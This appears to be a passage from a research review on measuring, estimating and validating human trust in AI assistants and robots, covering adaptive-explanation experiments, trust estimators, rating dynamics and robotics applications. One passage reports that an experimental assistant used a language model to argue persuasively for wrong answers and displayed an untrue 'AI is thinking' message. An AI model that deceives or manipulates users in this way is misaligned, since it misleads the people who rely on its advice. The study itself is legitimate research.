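In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested an assistant that changes what it shows when the user's trust is low or high. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and this rating determined what the assistant did on the next question.

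In one task, people with at least an undergraduate degree answered school science questions and were right 67% of the time on their own. In the other, medical doctors chose among four diagnoses and were right 74% of the time on their own. Each condition had 30 people in the science task and 20 in the diagnosis task.

Trust was therefore always reported rather than simulated or estimated. Most of the experiments simulated the AI with a program that drew right and wrong answers at random. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time when its confidence was accurate and 64% of the time when it was overconfident.

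A preliminary study without any adaptation found that reported trust predicted what people did next. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The later experiments tried four responses:

| Reported trust | What the assistant did | Effect at those moments |
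|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Gave reasons for its answer | Rejection of correct advice fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | Gave reasons why it might be wrong | Acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Below 5 | Showed an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds | Little change |
| Above 8 | Made the person wait 10 seconds before the final answer | Less inappropriate reliance, better accuracy |

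These figures cover only questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The two kinds of explanation also worked when used in the same session. In a final experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy at moments of low or high trust was 67.8% with adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

Unlike many tests of adaptive systems, this one included groups who saw explanations on every question. They benefited less than the groups who saw explanations only when their trust rating called for them, and doctors who always saw supporting reasons became less accurate. Showing explanations is therefore probably not enough to help. The test did not include a group that saw explanations equally often but at random moments, which would have shown whether the trust rating was a good way to choose when to show them.

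The comparison at low and high trust also provides weaker evidence than a randomised experiment normally would. An explanation can change a person's later trust, so the adaptive group's low-trust moments may come from different people and questions than the other group's. Srinivasan and Thomason's test of the differences accounts for repeated answers from the same person, but does not correct for this possible mismatch.

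High trust can also be justified. Someone who rates their trust at 9 for an assistant that is right 95% of the time would still see arguments against its answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability, as a calibration system would.

The manipulation objection also applies to this method. Another language model wrote a convincing case for whichever answer the simulated AI gave, including wrong ones, and the "AI is thinking" message was untrue.

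### From ratings to logs and conversations

A designer could keep asking users to rate their trust. In a separate check, people who gave a rating after each question were right 61.9% of the time and those who did not were right 60.2%, so the ratings did not seem to disrupt the task. Someone drafting a contract with a chatbot would probably have less patience for repeated rating requests.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested whether a program could estimate trust from the interaction record. They set up five estimators on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30. The F1 score in the table combines the share of an estimator's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

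| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| First-order rule for successes and failures | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same rule, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

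Even the highest correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. If users had low trust on 20 out of 100 questions, an estimator with an F1 score of 0.5 might raise 20 alarms, of which 10 are correct. The assistant would then give supporting reasons in 10 cases where the user didn't need them, perhaps making the user rely on it too much, and give none in 10 cases where the user did need them.

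However, the first four estimators are weak versions of the idea. They use the AI's accuracy and confidence, and in one case the user's accuracy, but not whether the user switched to the AI's answer. They also have no parameters specific to each user. A filter that used the switches and a few ratings from each person might do considerably better.

Conversations offer more evidence of trust than a log of right and wrong answers, and Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate trust from them. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) reports a pilot in which a language model read five successive conversations between a professor and a student and described how their trust in each other was developing. That task differs considerably from estimating a user's trust in the model itself. A user who writes "Are you sure?" may doubt the answer. One who asks for a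 source may also doubt it, or her employer may require sources for everything. Researchers would need users' own trust ratings during the conversation to learn what each cue means.

A trust estimator would need to measure the kind of trust that predicts reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, 38–44% of participants changed their decision from approval to rejection. The study measured several kinds of trust, but only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. An estimator that detected friendliness in a user's messages could therefore give a high trust estimate for someone who is about to ignore the advice.

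### Ratings that do not move

Biswas and colleagues reanalysed data from 240 people who each made ten decisions with an AI in three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI was right and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a Bayesian calculation implied. The ratings that did move went 95% as far. Biswas and colleagues treat the 95% figure as only descriptive because it excludes every case in which a person left the rating unchanged, but it still shows how an average can mislead. For example, if someone lowers the slider by 15 points after every third failure and leaves it alone after the others, a model that predicts a 5-point drop each time will match the average change but mispredict the change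 after every failure.

Participants were more likely to change their rating after a more surprising outcome. But those who never moved the slider had seen outcomes about as surprising as the others had, and their ratings at the end of a task were further from the AI's true accuracy (an average error of 0.295 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.211). It is unclear whether their beliefs stayed the same or they didn't bother to report small changes. A modeller could allow for both possibilities with one rule for whether the rating changes and another for how far it moves.

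Ten decisions are also too few to tell which rule a person follows. Biswas and colleagues simulated people who followed known rules and then tried to identify the rules from ten ratings. They succeeded in 60% of cases for people who never updated, 48% for people who responded only to strong evidence, and 40% for people who responded differently to good and bad news. For the other four rules, the success rate was 4–16%.

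### Sustained use and updated models

All of these results come from people who used the AI only briefly. Li and Steyvers' participants finished in about nine minutes, and Srinivasan and Thomason's in about 15 to 20. Li and colleagues' participants made 20 decisions, Biswas and colleagues' made 30, and Tejeda and colleagues' classified up to 256 pictures. Participants in all of these experiments also saw the right answer after every decision, and Li and colleagues say their model may depend on this feedback.

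*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should study whole sequences of interaction instead of single answers. It describes a programmer who accepts an assistant's code, becomes cautious after some errors, and relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. This is an illustration, not data. Unlike in the experiments, however, the programmer can run the code, so some errors show up at once, while others may stay hidden for months.

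The AI itself will also change over months. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling users about an update can help repair trust after failures.

A trust model can represent such a notice by discounting old experience. Suppose a user's totals in the Beta model are 90 for good experience and 10 for bad, so trust is 0.90, and each failure adds 1 to the bad total. If the user isn't told about the update, ten failures in a row lower trust only to 0.82. If a notice leads the user to give old experience a tenth of its former weight, the totals become 9 and 1, and the same ten failures lower trust to 0.45. The estimator would need data on when the AI was updated and whether the user had read the notice.

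## Validation evidence and practical use

Researchers often call a trust model "validated", which can mean that it fits the trust reports used to build it, predicts new reports, predicts what people do, or helps a team when a machine acts on its estimates. Each of these claims needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | Test it needs | Studies that ran one |
|---|---|---|
| The model fits past reports | Compare its output with the ratings that set its parameters | Gao and Lee; Guo and colleagues (TIP) |
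| The model predicts new reports | Withhold some ratings, or some people, and predict them | Guo and Yang; Xu; Soh and colleagues |
| The model predicts reliance | Predict whether each person will accept, reject or intervene | Li, Lu and Yin |
| Acting on the estimate improves team results | Have people work with machines that do and don't use it | Chen and colleagues; the Michigan State study of asking for help |

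A good fit is the easiest to achieve, since a model with a separate parameter for every rating would reproduce all the ratings exactly but have no way to predict the next one. Predicting a later rating from the same person is easier than predicting a stranger's rating, which is itself easier to predict when the task is familiar. The new users in Guo and Yang's study, for example, used similar drones on the same mission as the earlier users and supplied some ratings of their own.

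Models that predict reliance should be compared with a rule that always predicts the most common behaviour. In the Michigan State experiment, supervisors interrupted 18% of the robot's attempts at hard tasks, so a rule that never predicts an interruption would be right for 82% of those attempts. A model can also predict reliance without representing trust. If supervisors take over mainly when the task is hard, task difficulty alone may be enough to predict reliance.

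Team results can improve even if the trust model is poor. The table-clearing robot, for example, might have done just as well by always starting with the bottles. Even an accurate trust estimate won't improve results if the robot has no better action available.

Some researchers test only for a statistical association between the model's output and people's ratings, which is weaker than any of these claims. Alzahrani and colleagues had people work with NAO, a small humanoid robot, over four sessions. Their model moves trust part of the way towards a score for the latest experience, much as Gao and Lee's model moves it towards the operator's estimate of the automation.

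The experience score is based on the robot's performance, the person's control decisions, and their attitude to risk and ambiguity. Participants' questionnaire ratings and the session number both significantly predicted the model's output. This improves on an earlier model by Ahmad and colleagues, whose output depended on the session number but not on ratings. But an association doesn't show how large the errors are. A large enough study would find a significant association even if the output rose by only half a point for every 10 points on the questionnaire, and a robot couldn't use such an estimate.

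### What the 2026 review counted

Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, give the broadest picture of how researchers test these models. They searched three databases for papers from 2013 to 2023 and found 1,916. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 101 that proposed a mathematical model of trust and tested it in some kind of experiment.

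Of 101 papers on computational trust models, 54 used only deterministic models, 28 only probabilistic ones, 8 only machine learning and 2 only game theory, while 9 combined approaches. Researchers tested the models only in simulation in 55 papers, only in the real world in 30 and only online in 8. The other 8 papers used more than one setting.

The overall figure of 30 real-world tests makes research on people's trust in robots look better tested than it is, because half of the papers are partly or wholly about the robot's own trust. In 40 papers, the robot judges whether to trust a person or another robot, and 10 more model trust in both directions. Including those 10, 61 papers model trust in the robot. Going by the review's table, only about 18 of these 61 include a test with a physical machine, compared with about 19 of the 40 that model only the robot's own trust.

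The labels for the settings can also mislead. "Simulation" covers purely numerical work, in which researchers choose values for a robot's reliability or transparency and check that the equations respond sensibly. These tests support none of the four claims because they don't measure anyone's trust. But "simulation" also covers TIP, which Guo and colleagues tested with human participants. "Online" includes experiments that people attended in person, such as the four-drone mission. "Real world" means that the experiment used a physical machine, usually in a laboratory.

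Vinanzi and colleagues excluded models derived solely from a regression on trust ratings in a user study, unless the researchers then tested the model in a second study. They also excluded work on explainable AI, so their counts are of little use for assessing models of trust in AI advice. Because every paper had to include an experiment, the counts also can't be used to estimate how many models are untested. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes the models developed over several decades as mainly conceptual, often with components that are hard to measure.

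About a quarter of the 101 papers measured success by the trust value their own model computed. This makes some sense when the robot is the one doing the trusting, since the value affects what the robot does. It would be circular as evidence of a person's trust, because a model that computes high trust whenever the robot performs well will do so whether or not anyone trusts the robot.

### A count that seems too low

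The review states that only two papers compared their results with other published frameworks. These are Rishwaraj and Ponnambalam's 2017 paper about robots that judge other robots and Xu and Dudek's 2015 paper on OPTIMo.

However, Guo and Yang, whose paper is also among the 101, compared the Beta model with both OPTIMo and a model of Lee and Moray's type. The review's table lists this only as a "comparison with baseline". Nam and colleagues, whose 2020 swarm paper is also in the pool, measured improvement against an existing model. The table also lists comparisons with other or similar models in papers by Ali and colleagues and by Lang and colleagues.

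The correct number is thus at least four and perhaps six or more, but even six out of 101 is very few. Most researchers choose their own task, measure and baseline, so there is usually no way to tell whether one group's model is better than another's. Vinanzi and colleagues recommend shared datasets and baselines for this reason.

### What counts as the right answer

To score a model, researchers need a ground truth, meaning values they treat as correct. *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* observes that models tend to start either from people's yes-or-no decisions to trust or from ratings on a subjective scale, but both starting points have problems.

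People who give a single trust rating have to decide for themselves what trust means. Participants in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* worked with a robot that grasped and stowed objects. They could move a trust slider whenever they liked, but the researchers didn't define trust for them. In an exit survey, 85% of the answers about what had changed people's trust mentioned the robot's accuracy or where it stowed things, and 15% mentioned how it behaved. Most people therefore used the slider much as the researchers hoped. But one was unsure what trust meant, and another had moved the slider to find out whether it affected the robot. In an adaptive system it would affect the robot, so users might start to treat the slider as a control.

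Longer questionnaires cover more aspects of trust, though they don't all cover the same ones. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two established questionnaires. One asks people to judge the robot's performance, such as the percentage of the time it was reliable. The other asks about their experience, such as whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. Someone working beside a fast, accurate robot arm might rate it 95% reliable and still feel uneasy whenever it moves, so a model that predicts one score well may predict the other badly.

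The unease questionnaire had an internal consistency of 0.95 out of 1, meaning that people who scored high on one item tended to score high on the others. This makes the total score less noisy, but it doesn't show that the items measure trust rather than, say, physical comfort.

Long questionnaires are also a burden when trust changes quickly. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used a 14-item scale designed for repeated measurement, with behaviour as a secondary check. Answering 14 items after each of 100 trials would mean 1,400 answers, so studies that collect a rating on every trial usually use a slider.

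Noise in the slider limits how accurate any model can appear. If people typically place it 5 points too high or too low, even a perfect model of their trust would have an RMSE of 5 points. Guo and Yang's error of 7.2 points would then include only about 5.2 points of error in predicting trust itself, since independent errors add as squares:

$$\sqrt{7.2^2 - 5^2} \approx 5.2$$

Researchers could estimate this noise by occasionally asking for the same rating twice with nothing happening in between, although some people would remember their first answer and repeat it.

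### How asking changes the answer

The paper on the anytime slider considers resetting it after each grasp or trial. It warns that a reset might prompt people to rate their trust at that moment instead of when they felt it change, and that prompting for more ratings would alter their attention.

Participants in the drone mission who had just estimated how often the drones were right may have based their trust ratings on that estimate. If so, ratings in the experiment would follow the drones' record more closely than trust does in ordinary work, which would favour models whose only input is that record. Researchers could check this by asking one group about both reliability and trust, and another only about trust.

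### Different people, different scales

People also use the same scale differently. If Mina keeps the slider between 60 and 80 while Jonas uses everything from 0 to 100, the same failure might move Mina from 80 to 70 and Jonas from 100 to 50, which is half of each person's usual range. A model that predicts no change would be off by 10 points for Mina and 50 for Jonas, so an average RMSE depends mostly on people who, like Jonas, use a wide range. A robot that offers an explanation whenever trust falls below 60 would offer one to Jonas but not to Mina.

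Dividing each person's ratings by their own range would make the two drops equal. But a robot needs that range during the session, and researchers know it only afterward. Rescaling would also hide real differences between people. Someone whose ratings stay between 60 and 80 may be cautious with sliders, or their trust may really change very little.

### When reports and actions disagree

*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) finds that researchers measure trust through behaviour less often than through questionnaires. The main behavioural measures are whether people intervene in a robot's task and whether they delegate a task to it. The review argues that researchers who use these measures have to show that the behaviour reflects the attitude of trust.

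Trust ratings and intervention rates do not always change together. When Xu's drone supervisors repeated routes, their ratings changed but their rate of intervention stayed about the same. Both measures could still be right, since the supervisors may have trusted the drone more and still steered by hand where the coastline was difficult.

The right measure for validating a trust estimate depends on what the machine will do with it. A robot deciding whether to reach for a wine glass needs to predict whether the person will stop it, so its model should be tested on how well it predicts interventions. A car that tries to correct a driver's overtrust needs an estimate of what the driver believes, because an overtrusting driver who hasn't yet had a reason to intervene may behave exactly like a well-calibrated one. Physiological classifiers trained on the machine's reliability, like those from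 Purdue, have no direct measure of interventions or beliefs.

### Why the last report is hard to beat

Trust usually changes slowly, so a rule that predicts no change from the person's last report can have a small average error and still miss the changes that matter most.

Take someone who rates their trust after each of 100 trials. The rating stays at 80 for the first 50 trials. On trial 51 the robot fails badly and the rating falls to 50, then it climbs by 3 points per trial and is back at 80 on trial 61, where it stays. The last-report rule is off by 30 points on trial 51, by 3 points on each of the next ten trials, and by nothing on the rest:

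$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{30^2 + 10 \times 3^2}{100}} \approx 3.1$$

Compare this with a model that foresees the drop but is always 4 points too high or too low.

| Method | RMSE over 100 trials | Error when trust drops |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last report | 3.1 | 30 |
| Model that foresees the drop | 4.0 | 4 |

The last-report rule has the lowest RMSE, but it always predicts no change, so it could never warn a robot that trust is about to fall. Researchers therefore need to report it as a baseline and also score predictions of change separately. They could give the error on trials just after a failure, or count how many drops of at least 10 points the model predicted correctly and how many it predicted that didn't happen. These scores need more data than an overall RMSE because each person sees few failures in a session.

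### One step ahead or many

A person's last trust report becomes a less accurate estimate of their current trust as the report gets older. If trust moves up or down at random by 3 points per trial, the typical error after $h$ trials is $3\sqrt{h}$, which is 3 points after one trial, 9.5 after ten and 15 after 25. The table shows these errors, averaged over all the trials between reports, alongside the results Guo and Yang obtained from real participants at the same intervals.

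| Trials between reports | Last-report rule, invented person | Beta model, real participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 8.5 |

For this invented person, the last-report rule's error is clearly smaller at short intervals, about the same at ten trials and larger at 25. If trust moved by only 2 points per trial, the rule's error at 25 trials would be 7.2, and its error would be smaller at every interval. The comparison is only an illustration, since real trust doesn't move at random. Running the last-report rule on the participants' own ratings would show at which intervals, if any, its error is smaller in practice.

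Testing a model one trial after each trust report gives little information about how it would do in a workplace where people report their trust once a day. Researchers should state how old the last report was for each prediction, and preferably show the error for reports of several ages.

Guo and Yang's model predicts trust after a given task using the record of the robot's successes and failures up to and including that task, so even its predictions 25 trials after a report are not forecasts in the usual sense. A planner has no such record for future tasks. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, it has about a 35% chance of completing the next ten tasks without a failure, so a planner has to consider many possible records and the trust that would follow from each. It also has to predict how trust would differ between actions, such as moving a bottle first or a glass first. Ratings from people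 who watched only one order are weak evidence about trust under the other order.

### Better than what?

The conclusion from testing a machine that acts on a trust model depends as much on the baseline as on the result. According to Vinanzi and colleagues, the vast majority of papers compare a system that accounts for trust with the same system ignoring trust. For example, Saeidi and colleagues (2017) tested a scheme that used trust to divide control of a drone between a person and an autopilot, and compared it with a version that ignored trust.

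Comparing a machine that responds to estimated trust with one that does not tests the estimate together with everything else the machine does differently. Suppose a team scores 60 points with a robot that never asks for help, 70 with one that asks for help with every hard task, and 71 with one that asks when it estimates that trust is low. Ten of the 11 points gained with the third robot then come from asking for help, and only one comes from estimating trust. The designer might reasonably prefer the simple rule of asking on every hard task, which needs no training data and is easier to explain to users.

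A stricter test would keep the amount of adaptation constant. The researcher would pair participants and give the second person in each pair the same requests for help, at the same moments, as the first. Only the first person's requests would then depend on that person's own trust. If the first group did better, timing the requests to their trust must have helped.

Few experiments include even a simple fixed rule. Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment did, but their assistant used trust ratings that people had just given, so the result supports adapting to trust but not any particular way of estimating it.

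### Collaborative assembly

Human-robot collaboration is the largest area in the review, with 32 of the 101 papers. Many concern manufacturing, where a person and a robot arm assemble parts, pass objects to each other or carry a load. Manufacturing suits trust models because the work repeats, the robot's speed and errors are easy to record, and the person can usually see at once whether a part fits.

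In 2016, Rahman and colleagues had a person and a robot assemble LEGO bricks together, using a model of trust in both directions. They divided the subtasks according to trust and compared the team's performance with and without this rule. Sadrfaridpour and colleagues modelled a joint assembly line with an equation like Lee and Moray's, adding changes in the human worker's performance. They compared manual, autonomous and collaborative control. In a later experiment with a physical robot, Sadrfaridpour and Wang compared four ways of controlling it and found a statistically significant reduction in workload.

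Lower workload is useful on an assembly line, but it is indirect evidence about trust. A robot that adjusts its pace to a tired worker could reduce workload even if its "trust" estimate only measures recent performance. These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that the estimate is useful for controlling the robot than that it measures trust.

### Search and surveillance

Another 14 papers deal with reconnaissance, which includes searching for survivors, detecting threats and patrolling an area. Most of the tests are simulations, partly because flying a team of real drones is expensive. Of the 12 papers that model trust in aerial robots, 10 used only simulation.

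Pang and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to predict, from data about a drone's flight through a city, how much an operator would trust the flight. A planner could use such a model to choose a route that an operator will accept. Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a physical robot for coal mine rescue. They compared three methods of controlling its navigation, looking at the paths the robot took and how smooth those paths were. These are sensible measures of navigation, but they don't show whether the model tracked the operator's trust.

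Simulated missions also lack real danger. A participant who loses points when a simulated soldier is hurt has much less at stake than a rescuer who sends a colleague into a building.

### Driving

Nine papers are about autonomous vehicles. In seven of them, either the subject is people's trust in the vehicle or the vehicle is being judged. Five of those seven used only simulation, and one used an online questionnaire.

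The exception is an on-road study by Hsieh and colleagues, *Adaptive Driving Assistant Model (ADAM) for Advising Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They collected trust measurements from people in a Tesla, then trained three kinds of classifier on data from the vehicle: a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. They judged the classifiers on their accuracy in classifying trust, and compared models that used different sources of information.

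Drivers are vulnerable on a real road in a way that they aren't in a simulator. Vehicle data are also easy to collect in ordinary use, because the car already records them and the driver needs no electrodes. But the study used data from the drives for later training and testing, so it is evidence that a program can predict trust on the road. It didn't test whether a car that acted on the predictions would be safer. Researchers can't make a car fail on purpose on public roads, as they can in a simulator, so they will see fewer of the sharp drops in trust that are most important for an estimator to detect.

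Surveys of owners cover much longer periods of use. *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles* reports a survey of Tesla drivers about Autopilot, which assists with driving, and Summon, which moves the parked car without anyone in the driver's seat. Drivers reported high trust in both. Those whose cars had behaved unexpectedly trusted Autopilot less, but trust in both systems rose over time regardless of such experience. Trust was also higher among frequent users.

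These results fit the idea that failures lower trust and continued use raises it, but they can't be used to test a model's equations. Drivers who lost trust may have stopped using the system or ignored the survey. Trust could also lead people to use a system more, or frequent use could raise trust by giving them more chances to see the system work.

### Surgery

The review includes one surgical system, by Yan and colleagues (2022), for operations inside blood vessels. Their equation updates trust based on the surgeon's performance, the robot's performance and the number of undesired operations. In a test with a physical robot, they measured accuracy and success rate in steering a guidewire, the thin wire that leads other instruments through a vessel, into one of the vessel's branches.

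Surgery poses unusual problems for a trust model. A surgeon may take over because of the patient's anatomy rather than anything the robot did, and serious failures should be too rare to provide much training data. Guidewire accuracy is a suitable measure of the system's performance, but it doesn't measure whether the equation's trust estimates matched how much surgeons trusted the robot.

### Since 2023

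The review's search ended in December 2023, so it can't show whether hospitals, factories or carmakers have since begun to use trust estimators. The more recent experiments by Williams, Rindfuss, Webb and their colleagues took place in simulations or a test area. All three produced data that could improve an estimator, but none tested one in people's ordinary work.
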